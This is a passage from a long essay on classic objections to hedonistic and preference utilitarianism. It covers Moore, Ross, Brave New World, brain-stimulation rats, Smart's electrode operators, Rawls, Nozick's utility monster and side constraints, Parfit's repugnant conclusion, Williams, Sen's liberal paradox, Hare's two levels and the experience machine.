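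The principle threatens the hedonist's arithmetic, which counts a given amount of pleasure the same whatever accompanies it. Moore also rejected Sidgwick's assumption that a unit of pain exactly cancels a unit of pleasure. Skelton (2024) reports in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Moore thought pain a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, and later came to doubt that pleasure had any value by itself. That view makes it much harder to justify hurting some people to please others.

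Moore also claimed that beauty is good even if nobody ever experiences it, which is a stronger claim than he needed to reject hedonism. Sidgwick had said that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever contemplate. Moore asked readers to compare a world full of mountains, rivers and sunsets with a world that is one heap of filth, with nobody ever able to see either. He thought it plainly better that the beautiful one should exist. A hedonist can reply that anyone who pictures the two worlds is looking at them in imagination. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore retreated to the view that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

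His more moderate idea, that pleasure is a necessary part of something better, has lasted longer. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) describes how Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan have since applied the idea of organic unities to welfare, holding that a person's good is a whole that combines something like pleasure with something like knowledge.

### Ross's universes

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) imagined two universes with equal amounts of pleasure. Everybody is thoroughly virtuous in one and highly vicious in the other. If pleasure is the only good, the two universes are equally good. Ross thought the first was obviously better and concluded that virtue must be good in itself.

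Ross expected hedonists to object that the comparison is unfair, because virtuous people make one another happier and their universe would contain more pleasure. He answered that much pleasure and pain has nothing to do with how people behave. The virtuous universe might have more disease, for example, which could make the totals equal.

Ross's second pair of universes have equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. For example, each might have 500 virtuous people and 500 vicious ones. In the first, each virtuous person has a net pleasure of 10 and each vicious person has minus 4, while in the second these figures are swapped. Net pleasure totals 3,000 in both, but Ross thought very few people would hesitate to prefer the first. He concluded that it is good in itself for people to be happy in proportion to their merit. Ross therefore listed four goods: virtue, pleasure, pleasure in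 proportion to merit, and knowledge.

Heathwood thinks hedonists have a good answer as long as they are talking about welfare. If a person has knowledge, friends and virtue but takes no interest in any of them and gets no enjoyment from them, it is hard to see how that person is any better off. This answer does not work when the question is which universe is better, since a universe cannot take an interest in anything. So a hedonist about welfare can agree with Ross that the virtuous universe is better, and add that it is not better for anyone in it. A hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure makes outcomes better, must reject Ross's judgement or explain it away.

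Ross's own ranking of the goods also has problems. He held that no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue. One of his reasons was that, if the two were on a single scale, intense enough pleasure in an act of cruelty could be good on the whole. Skelton replies that some slightly malicious pleasures, such as laughing at another person's minor mishap, do seem good on the whole. One could avoid approving of pleasure in torture by saying that each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, up to some ceiling. Skelton also imagines someone telling a lie to get surplus medicine that would prevent a serious illness. If the lie damages the liar's character very slightly, Ross's ranking seems to imply that it is better to be ill, which is hard to believe. A government guided by this ranking could make people miserable to make them slightly more virtuous, although Ross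 also recognised separate duties not to harm people.

Smart asked whether pleasure in cruelty is bad when it harms nobody. He imagined a universe containing only one being, who falsely believes that others are being tortured and is delighted by it. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, and better than one in which the same false belief saddens the being, because the deluded sadist is happy and can harm nobody. He attributed our repugnance to conditioning. He argued that real sadists invariably do harm, so we learn to find their pleasure repugnant, just as we would learn to find cheese disgusting if we got an electric shock every time we tasted it. He did not feel "very moved to argue the point" with anyone who disagreed.

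### *Brave New World* and manufactured contentment

Moore's isolated pleasure and Ross's vicious universe both obviously lack something people care about, but in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), hardly anyone feels that anything is missing. The World State grows its citizens in bottles and deprives the lower-caste embryos of oxygen so they will be fit only for simple work. Nurses use sirens and electric shocks to make infants of one worker caste hate books and flowers. Sleeping children hear recordings about how glad they are to belong to their caste. Adults have undemanding jobs, casual sex and soma, a drug that takes away unhappiness without a hangover. The hatchery's director explains that conditioning aims to make people like a social destiny they cannot escape.

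Huxley's *Brave New World* raises a difficulty for preference utilitarians as well as for hedonists. A government can satisfy people by giving them what they want, or by making them want what it plans to give them. A hedonist must judge the two methods equally good if they are equally pleasant. Someone who counts the satisfaction of actual desires must do the same if they satisfy desires equally well, and the second method may be cheaper. Preference utilitarians who count only informed preferences can object that many citizens would want a different life if they knew about it. But this objection hardly applies to the lowest caste, who could not understand the alternatives because the State damaged their brains before birth.

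Consent, which Bentham treated as evidence, is worthless as evidence here because the conditioning could have made people approve of almost any life. The State also has few refusals to override, because it has shaped people's wishes before they are able to refuse anything.

The hedonist can answer that every desire has a cause, that ordinary parents also shape their children without asking them, and that if the result is pleasant, it shouldn't matter who designed it. Bentham said much the same about children who had become happy machines. A critic therefore has to find something wrong with the World State other than its influence on people. Some plausible objections are that it stunts abilities people would otherwise have had, designs people for stability rather than for their own sake, and makes it nearly impossible for them to change their minds later. But a strict hedonist will count each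 of these against the World State only if it reduces pleasure.

Huxley gives the State an intelligent defender, the World Controller Mustapha Mond. Mond describes an experiment in which the government settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste and left them to run it. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years there was a civil war. After 19,000 people had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond also suppresses a biology paper because it might lead clever people to think that the purpose of life is greater knowledge or a finer consciousness instead of happiness, though he thinks this idea may well be true.

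Mond's opponent is John, who grew up outside the State on a reservation in New Mexico and has read Shakespeare. John says he wants poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond then lists what that right includes, such as old age, disease, hunger and constant fear of tomorrow, and John claims all of it.

John might mean that a life with poetry and danger is better for him even if it is less pleasant, a view close to Moore's. Or he might mean that the decision is his, whether or not it makes him better off. Defenders of rights make the second claim. They reject maximisation but can still accept hedonism about welfare.

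A hedonist can fairly reply that Huxley's comparison is unfair, because the State's pleasures are shallow and a hedonist planner could aim for richer ones. Huxley wrote in a 1946 foreword that he had offered John only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia or a primitive one in a village, and that he would now add a third. But the hedonist's reply objects only to the quality of the pleasures the State provides. If its scientists made soma good enough, the hedonist would have no objection left, but John would still refuse it.

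### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In the 1950s, it began to seem that scientists might be able to produce pleasure directly. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, put an electrode into a rat's brain and gave it quarter-second bursts of current as it moved around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

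Olds and Peter Milner followed this up with fifteen rats in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Each rat could press a lever to send a brief pulse of current into its own brain. Olds and Milner measured how much of the time each rat spent pressing with the current on and with it off. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time pressing when the current was on, and 6 to 21 per cent when it was off. One of them pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Some of Olds's later rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour, or kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

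The effect of the current depended on the electrode's location. In another early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats worked to get the current at 36 sites and to avoid it at 11. At the other 29, it had no effect on motivation.

NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the two researchers inferred the stimulation was rewarding in itself, because rats pressed for it about as readily as animals work for natural rewards. The claim that the rats enjoyed it was a tempting further step. Olds later wrote that many people regarded the stimulated regions as the brain's counterparts of the "good things of life".

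Later research by Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, makes that further step much less secure. Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward, the motivation to get it, from "liking" it, the pleasure it gives. He measures liking by watching a rat's face rather than by what the rat works for. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of the brain involved in reward. These rats would not feed themselves, but they reacted to sugar as before. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat eagerly by stimulating another region, the lateral hypothalamus. The rats showed no more signs of liking sugar than usual, and if anything seemed to like it less.

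A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour may be driven by a craving that each pulse of brain stimulation renews, and may get little pleasure from it. Olds and Milner's rats may still have felt pleasure, because Berridge and Valenstein stimulated a different region and a rat's facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what it feels. Berridge's group has since found small areas where opioid drugs increase the signs of liking, so it may be possible to produce pleasure artificially by another method.

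A hedonist has no reason to recommend electrodes that cause craving without pleasure. Preference utilitarians may find this case harder, since a rat with these electrodes gets what it wants. They would need to explain why such wants don't count, or count for less.

### Smart's electrode operators

Smart first published his defence of utilitarianism as *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (1961). In the 1973 revision, he starts from the rats and imagines "the voluptuary of the future", a bald man with electrodes sticking out of his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1962 that such possibilities reduce hedonism to absurdity.

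Smart first deals with the practical objections. The man does a full day's work, spends a few hours at home with his electrodes, and suffers no ill effects. Hedonists usually prefer poetry to drinking because of its fecundity, which no longer matters when the electrode pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat. Machines may eventually do most of the work, leaving people free to spend most of their time this way. Smart thinks a pure hedonist would have to call this the millennium humanity has been striving for. His own reaction is "Surely not". He wants to say that people were made for higher things, though he knows that they evolved and were not made for anything. Unlike Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974, the electrodes supply only pleasure, without the illusion of living another life.

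In considering whether the man is happy, Smart is sure that he is contented, meaning roughly that he has few unsatisfied desires, and that he is enjoying himself. For the claim about enjoyment, Smart relies on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy oneself is to be doing what one wants to do and not to want to do anything else. Berridge's distinction is a problem for this definition, because a man with a craving might satisfy it while feeling very little pleasure.

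Smart is less sure about "happy", because we would be contented once the electrodes were running but are not contented with the idea now, when we want to write a book or get into a cricket team. If told that from tomorrow we would be forced to become electrode operators, we would be annoyed, even if we knew that we would be perfectly satisfied afterwards. We can also want something now that we know we will not enjoy when it comes. Smart once bought a ticket for a mountain cable car knowing that he would soon wish he hadn't, and he would have been annoyed if the seller had refused him.

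He concludes that "happy" is mainly descriptive but partly evaluative. It would be absurd to call someone happy if he was always in pain or hardly ever enjoyed himself. But someone who calls a contented man happy also looks favourably on that state of mind and is contented at the prospect of being in it himself. Two people could therefore agree about everything the electrode operator feels and still disagree about whether he is happy.

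This helps explain why people resist forced happiness, but it leaves open how much their resistance should count. As with the compulsory treatment, a hedonist counts it only as a small loss of pleasure, and a preference utilitarian must decide whether the wishes that the operation creates also count.

A review of *Utilitarianism for and against* uses Smart's admission to place him between hedonistic utilitarianism and Moore's "ideal" utilitarianism. That placement seems right, but Smart's point about the word "happy" is not enough to support it. A strict hedonist could accept everything he says about the word, stop using it, and tell people to maximise enjoyment. Smart himself describes the hedonist's ideal in those terms, as a state in which each person is enjoying himself. He departs from strict hedonism when he prefers some enjoyments to others for their own sake, and when he rejects the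 electrode society even though it contains the most enjoyment.

Smart illustrates the alternatives with rough algebra. Let *x* be how pleasant an experience is, and let *y* and *z* be other qualities, such as how much thought it involves. For Mill, the experience's value is like *x* × *y* × *z*, so an experience without pleasure is worth nothing, but pleasure is not all that counts. For Moore, it is more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, which can be above zero even when *x* is zero. Smart's reaction to the electrodes puts him near Mill, but he declines to take sides between Bentham and Mill, and states his theory in hedonistic terms "purely for simplicity of exposition". He does not think argument can settle the matter, because he believes that ultimate moral principles express attitudes.

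He also thought it made little difference to people's actual decisions. If a contented sheep were as good as a contented philosopher, he observed, then ideally there would be far fewer humans, perhaps just enough to look after millions of placid sheep. He didn't think this could ever become a practical issue, because even someone who believed in such a policy would have no chance of getting it adopted.

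## Rights, separate persons and the utility monster, 1970–1986

Moore, Ross and Smart had asked whether anything besides pleasure is good. From about 1970, philosophers and economists increasingly raised a different objection, that a larger total of well-being does not justify whatever one has to do to people to get it. This objection applies even if pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well.

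### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

John Rawls (1921–2002), a philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A sensible person puts up with an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, as though its members were a single person. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

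The dentist's patient suffers for a benefit he later enjoys himself, but when the compulsory treatment puts all the distress on ten people, nobody compensates them. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that an objection to every uncompensated loss would also rule out taxing the rich to help others, which most people accept and Rawls's own theory often requires. They also quote the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued in 1985 that having equal concern for everyone means treating their interests as a prudent person treats his own. If Hare is right, utilitarians can recognize that people are distinct and still weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

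Utilitarians may go wrong by treating people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner illustrate this objection with Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. They reply that a utilitarian can value each person's happiness separately, and that Connie ought to feel torn. They seem right about how a utilitarian should feel, but this doesn't help the ten people, because a planner who regretted each of their losses separately would still impose them.

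Another possibility is that small benefits to many people should never outweigh a great harm to one. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a man called Jones is in severe pain in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most people would rescue him however many are watching. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) showed that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we always choose to give one person another year of life rather than give everyone else another minute. A year contains about half a million minutes. If a community of just over a million people applies this rule once for each member, everybody gains a year, whereas choosing the minutes each time would have given everybody two.

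This is a strong argument against ignoring small benefits altogether. But it works because everyone in its example ends up better off, and Jones and the ten people who bear all the distress do not.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick (1938–2002), Rawls's colleague at Harvard, drew a stricter conclusion from the separateness of persons. In *Moral Constraints and the State*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that talk of an overall social good hides what happens when a government sacrifices someone. In his view, there are only individual people, and the government uses one of them to benefit the others. Society is not a large being that suffers now and benefits later. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that one can think it better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one without believing in such a being. That is true, but Nozick could agree that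 the outcome is better and still hold that not every means of bringing it about is permissible.

Nozick also saw that someone could care about rights and still miss this point, by treating violations as bad outcomes to minimise. He called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". It implies that the police should punish the prisoner they know to be innocent if this would prevent deadly riots, because one violation is fewer than several. If the prisoner's right is a side constraint, the police may not punish him, even to prevent a larger number of violations by other people.

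Nozick admitted that his argument from separateness prohibits only sacrificing one person for another. It does not rule out the government forcing the treatment on nine hundred people who would each be better off for it. To rule that out, he wrote, one has to emphasise that each individual has "his own life to lead". He did not develop this further argument, which is the one needed to defend people who refuse a benefit.

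He also largely avoided the question of whether constraints give way when the alternative is a moral catastrophe. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The criticism seems fair, because people's separateness may explain why it is wrong to hurt one person to benefit others slightly, but the claim that no benefit could ever be large enough to justify hurting someone needs further argument.

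### The utility monster

Nozick's most famous objection to utilitarianism takes up only a few lines of the same chapter. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Suppose a thousand people have ten units of food each. Each person gets 6 units of pleasure with the food and minus 5 without it, because they would starve. A monster gets 2 units of pleasure from every unit of food, however much it has already eaten. If it gets all the food, the people lose 11,000 units of pleasure and the monster gains 20,000, so a hedonistic utilitarian must let the people starve. Edgeworth's less capable people always kept something because the more capable enjoyed each extra portion less, but the monster enjoys every portion equally. Preference utilitarians face the same problem if a being's desires are strong enough.

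In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster. In a world of several billion people, giving everything to the monster would produce the greatest total utility only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know. Parfit suggested that its life would compare to ours as ours do to those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's oysters. A utilitarian can therefore say that our reaction to the monster should carry little weight, and that we might be less sure of our right to an equal share if we could grasp what its life was like.

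That is a good reply to the extreme case, but the objection doesn't depend on extremes. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Utilitarians must give the wizard more money, so the disabled person gets less income as well as less utility from it. On the square-root curve used earlier for Edgeworth's theory, the wizard would get 80 per cent of their combined income. Sen did not claim that disabled people in general get less from extra income. Many may get more, and utilitarians would then favour them, but because they would enjoy the money more and not because they are worse off.

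Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, changes the example so that the monster starts out suffering massively, and suggests that this may reverse our intuitions. Many people would probably accept some sacrifice to relieve its agony. But someone who gives extra weight to the worst off can help the suffering monster and refuse the happy one, while a hedonistic utilitarian has to help both if the gains are equal.

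Nozick noticed that humans may be utility monsters in relation to animals. The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* adds that people who object to the monster rarely count the squirrels in a valley they plan to flood for a dam. One answer is that humans have rights that animals lack. This did not satisfy Nozick, because it raises the question of whether other beings rank above humans. He imagined visitors from another planet who pass through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours and say they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities. Later writers have taken the possibility of beings with stronger claims than ours more seriously, and call some of them super-beneficiaries.

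### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit argued that the total view leads to much the same result as the utility monster, but through a large number of people rather than one unimaginable life. It ranks 1.1 trillion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each above ten billion people with very good lives worth 100 units each, because the larger population has the greater total. In a 1986 essay, Parfit suggested that lives in the larger population might contain little besides "muzak and potatoes".

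| Population | People | Units per life | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Z | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 1.1 trillion |

The total view implies that however good the lives in population A are, some larger population Z, whose members have lives barely worth living, would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The same problem arises if the total counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.

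Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. If ten billion people at 50 units are added to A, in some distant place where they affect nobody, no one is harmed and the new people have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how the addition makes things worse. If everybody then has 80 units, the total, the average and the worst-off person's share all rise, so this seems to be an improvement. But the result has twice as many people as A, at a lower level, and repeating the two steps leads towards Z. Parfit found no satisfactory way to avoid this. People who hold a person-affecting view can resist the first step by denying that the added lives make the world better, though they still have to explain why each small change doesn't lead to Z.

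A defender of side constraints can accept the total view's ranking of Z above A and still forbid anyone to replace A with Z. To make the replacement, a government might have to take 99 units from each of the ten billion people already alive, for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist. A hedonistic utilitarian who judges acts directly has to recommend the replacement if no better outcome is available.

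### Williams on integrity

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams focused more on the person who has to act than on the victims. In one of his examples, a colleague offers George, an unemployed chemist with small children, a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will do it. In another, a captain in a South American town is about to have twenty captives shot. He offers Jim, a visiting foreigner, the privilege of shooting one, and promises to free the others if he does.

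Williams thought utilitarians would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and would find both answers obvious. He disagreed about George, and although he thought Jim probably should shoot, he didn't think this was obvious. In his view, utilitarians overlook the difference between what a person does and what he fails to prevent someone else from doing. He thought they also treat George's deepest commitments as just one more source of satisfaction to weigh. He called it absurd to expect a man to "just step aside from his own project" whenever other people's projects change the utilitarian calculation.

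Hare replied that Williams was using "integrity" as a flattering name for the self-centred pursuit of one's projects. This is unfair to George, who is trying to avoid helping to kill people. But Hare has a point, because a commitment can be deep and still be selfish or cruel.

Williams's argument also gives people little protection against a sincere utilitarian, because someone whose deepest commitment is to the greatest total of pleasure does not betray himself by acting on it. Protecting the captives requires a reason why others may not shoot them, whatever those others care about.

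### Equal welfare, different treatment

Sen identified the assumption that lets utilitarians ignore how an outcome comes about. He called it "welfarism", the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on the welfare of the people in it. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), he compared three situations involving two people. In the first, one person is hungry and the other has plenty of food. In the second, the hungry person gets some of the other's food. In the third, no food changes hands, but the hungry person is a sadist and tortures the other.

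| Situation | Hungry person | Well-fed person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Food changes hands | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Torture | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Each person's number is the same in the last two situations, and so is the total. Therefore even a welfarist who cares about equality must say that if sharing the food improves things, torture improves them just as much. This holds whether the numbers measure pleasure or satisfied preferences. Sen and Williams say a utilitarian is interested in persons the way a statistician calculating national petrol consumption is interested in petrol tanks.

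Sen points out that anyone who gives a torturer's pleasure less weight than the pleasure of eating rejects welfarism, even if they think the torturer's pleasure has some value.

Ng defends welfarism by arguing that nothing would matter in a world whose inhabitants could never feel happy or miserable. He infers that things in our world matter only through their effects on such feelings. This does not follow, because feelings may be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that determines how much it matters, just as a fire needs oxygen but its size also depends on the fuel.

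### The liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, had earlier proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with unanimous preference. He considered rules for ranking outcomes according to people's preferences, and showed that no rule can meet three conditions together without sometimes producing a circular ranking:

- The rule works whatever preferences people have.
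- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have a pair of outcomes whose ranking they alone decide. This is minimal liberty. A typical pair would differ only in a personal matter, such as the colour of one's bedroom walls.

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it.

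| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude may choose between reading the book and nobody reading it, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd has the same liberty, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. *The Liberal Paradox* (Futility Closet, 2020) explains that a planner who follows these two rankings gives the book to Lewd. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so under the Pareto principle, Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it. Each outcome now ranks below another, so none is best.

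The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the first person decides between *x* and *y*, the second between *z* and *w*, and all four outcomes are different. Because the rule must work for any preferences, let them be

$$\text{first person: } w\succ x\succ y\succ z\qquad\text{second person: } y\succ z\succ w\succ x$$

and let everyone else also prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. By minimal liberty, *x* ranks above *y*, and *z* above *w*. By unanimity, *w* ranks above *x*, and *y* above *z*. Together these give

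$$x\succ y\succ z\succ w\succ x$$

which is a circle. If the pairs share one outcome, three outcomes form the circle, as they do with the book. If the pairs are the same, the two people can simply disagree.

The proof does not mention pleasure, so it is as much a problem for preference-based views as for hedonism. It is perhaps more of one, because many people adopt preference-based views in order to respect what others want. Utilitarians of both kinds can avoid the contradiction by denying that anyone has a liberty that holds regardless of total utility. Someone who wants to keep the liberty has to accept that people may end up with an outcome they all like less than another.

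Prude and Lewd might instead make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. But enforcing it would mean checking that Prude really reads the book, which would be illiberal. The economist James Mirrlees, in an essay that Sen and Williams published, suggested ignoring some of the unhappiness people feel about what others do when they could decide not to mind. That protects the two readers, but a strict hedonist cannot accept it, since the unhappiness is real. Changing the idea of liberty does not seem to help much either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the paradox can also arise when people describe the same events in different ways.

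### Rights as rules that maximise welfare

Many utilitarians reply that they can defend nearly all the usual rights without treating them as basic. The economist John Harsanyi, a rule utilitarian, argued in a 1977 essay that a society is better off with rights that people may not violate for mere social convenience, "barring extreme emergencies". Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, similarly argued that prohibiting torture and protecting liberty are sound principles because following them consistently is best for welfare in the long run.

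This explains well why ordinary governments should respect rights. Officials make mistakes and favour their friends, and people who expect interference live in fear. But if an agent could predict the effects of its acts almost perfectly, could not be resisted, and could keep what it had done secret, the rule that produces the most utility might be to override people whenever doing so raises the total. Harsanyi could insist on simpler rules, but rules are usually kept simple because people forget, misjudge and cheat, and those reasons don't apply to this agent.

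The agent might still do best to promise publicly to respect people's rights, so that they could plan their lives without worrying about it. This is a utilitarian reason for rights, but it no longer holds if the agent can break its promise secretly or stop people worrying some other way.

Harsanyi's other way to deal with Sen's torturer was to exclude sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences from the sum. Sen and Williams object that this is a moral judgement about which preferences deserve to count. A hedonist who made the same exclusion would also have to explain why some pleasures add nothing to the total.

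### Hare's two levels

In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), which Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare explained how a utilitarian could feel bound by rights. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At level 1, people follow fairly simple principles they learned as children, such as keeping promises. These are more than rules of thumb, because a well-brought-up person breaks them only with the greatest repugnance and feels indignant when others break them. At level 2, someone with plenty of time and full information works out which act would best satisfy everyone's desires, counting equal desires equally.

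Hare imagined an archangel who always does this second kind of thinking correctly. If he raised ordinary children, he would teach them firm principles rather than have them calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and the facts and would deceive themselves in their own favour. He would choose principles that usually lead people who accept them to do what he would do. He would also teach the children to calculate as well as they can when the principles conflict, when something very unusual happens, and when improving the principles they pass on.

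When critics describe a strange case in which utilitarians must do something terrible, Hare replies that our horror comes from level 1, where it serves us well. He gives the same reply even for a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews is so intense that it outweighs all their suffering. Hare's theory implies that the Nazi should get his way, but Hare says that such a person is unlikely ever to exist and that ordinary moral convictions did not develop to deal with one.

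Sen and Williams ask where the two kinds of thought are supposed to coexist. If one person has both, it is unclear whether he can still feel deep repugnance at breaking a promise while believing that the repugnance is only a useful device. Dividing them between different people results in Government House utilitarianism again. This second difficulty is more serious than the first, which seems manageable because people often keep a habit after learning why they have it.

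Hare did not mean his defence to restrain the archangel, an agent free of ignorance and bias. Such an agent should calculate, and should override someone if doing so has the best outcome. Ordinary people are ignorant and biased, so they should be cautious, but Hare wrote that the nearer they come to archangelic status, the more they can act against their principles on unusual occasions.

Hare has a reply that still restrains such an agent. He thought that cheating someone harms that person's interests even if they never find out, because they wanted not to be cheated. On his view, a secret violation therefore always does some harm, although other people's desires can outweigh it. Hedonists cannot use this reply, because they hold that a deception harms no one if it never affects how anyone feels.

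### Intuitions about unfamiliar cases

Hare's reply also raises the question of how far we should trust our reactions to strange examples. Smart had already said that we find a harmless sadist's pleasure repugnant because real sadists do harm. Similarly, our reaction to the utility monster may come from experience of tyrants who claimed to matter more than everybody else, since nobody has met a monster that truly gained more than its victims lost. Chappell and Meissner add that people are bad at grasping large numbers and react in much the same way to a million as to a billion. This gives a utilitarian some reason to distrust the common reaction to the repugnant conclusion.

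This reply is weaker against Sen. His example of disabled people is realistic, and his two-person example of torture contains no number larger than 15. Utilitarians also rely on intuitions that people formed in ordinary life, including the belief that more pleasure is always better. If unfamiliar cases make intuitions unreliable, utilitarians should be less certain of that belief too.

The reply is least reassuring when applied to the powerful agent. If our intuitions about its situation are worthless, we lose our grounds for objecting to what it does and have only its own calculation to go on. Hare said that in choosing principles we should weigh each case by its likelihood, so if such agents became likely, we could no longer dismiss them as fantasies.

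Utilitarians still have one reason for caution, because the people who appoint or educate such an agent may not share its knowledge. If they cannot check its calculations, they might well want it to be as reluctant to override people as Hare's archangel wants his children to be. That is a reason for them to choose a cautious agent, but not for an agent that is certain of its calculations to hold back.

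### The paradox of constraints

Utilitarians object to side constraints in turn, and Nozick himself stated their objection clearly. Suppose five killers are each about to murder someone, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. A side constraint forbids you to do it, but if murder is so terrible, it seems irrational to prefer five murders to one.

Nozick answered that constraints express the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means, so one may not use them for others' purposes without their consent. This principle explains what the constraints protect, but the five victims are also ends, and somebody will violate each of them. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended people's freedom to put their own projects ahead of the best outcome, which partly answers Williams. But he found no satisfactory rationale for forbidding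 people to harm one person to prevent more harm of the same kind.

The suggestion that each person should be especially concerned with his own wrongdoing does not quite explain constraints. You might have planted five bombs yesterday, repented, and discovered that you can disarm them only by killing someone today. Most defenders of constraints would still forbid the killing, although it would reduce the number of people you kill from five to one.

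Thomas Nagel offered a better explanation in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). His example is a driver who needs a car to save injured friends and can get the keys from a frightened woman only by twisting her grandchild's arm. If he does this, he aims to hurt the child, and he must twist harder if the child does not cry out. Nagel thought that being guided by an evil in this way is different from failing to prevent one, even when the outcome is better. A utilitarian can reply that the injured friends have no reason to care what the driver aims at.

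The paradox is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks constraints exist because violations are bad and should be minimised. It is less serious for someone who thinks a person's right limits what others may do to him and doesn't require them to minimise violations overall. That view is consistent, but it is hard to accept when one murder would prevent a million. Many of its defenders allow an exception at some point, though they can't say exactly where.

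In any case, the paradox does not justify the compulsory treatment. Forcing it on the nine hundred people who refuse would make them happier but would not prevent anyone else from being forced to do anything, so even a utilitarian of rights would oppose it.

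## The experience machine and the studies of it, 1974–2026

Nozick's best-known argument against hedonism about welfare comes from the same chapter as his side constraints and utility monsters. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in and expected most people to refuse.

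For decades many philosophers thought the experience machine argument came close to refuting hedonism. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 authors who said or implied this. Since 2010, experiments have made the argument look weaker, though perhaps not as weak as some of the experimenters believe.

### Nozick's argument

The argument is easiest to assess as a series of steps:

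1. If hedonism about welfare is true, a life is better or worse for the person living it only because of how it feels from the inside.
2. Life in the machine would feel much better than ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for you.
4. But most reasonable people, thinking only of their own good, would rather live in reality.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
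6. So hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people wanting something does not prove that it is good. Most people want wealth, but wealth may be good only for what it buys. The argument therefore depends on whether step 5 is the best explanation, and most of the experiments test rival explanations.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. First, we want to write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as though we had. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Third, the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can construct.

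He then imagined machines that would deal with some of these complaints. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result you wanted in the real world. He thought we would still find them disturbing, because they would live our lives for us.

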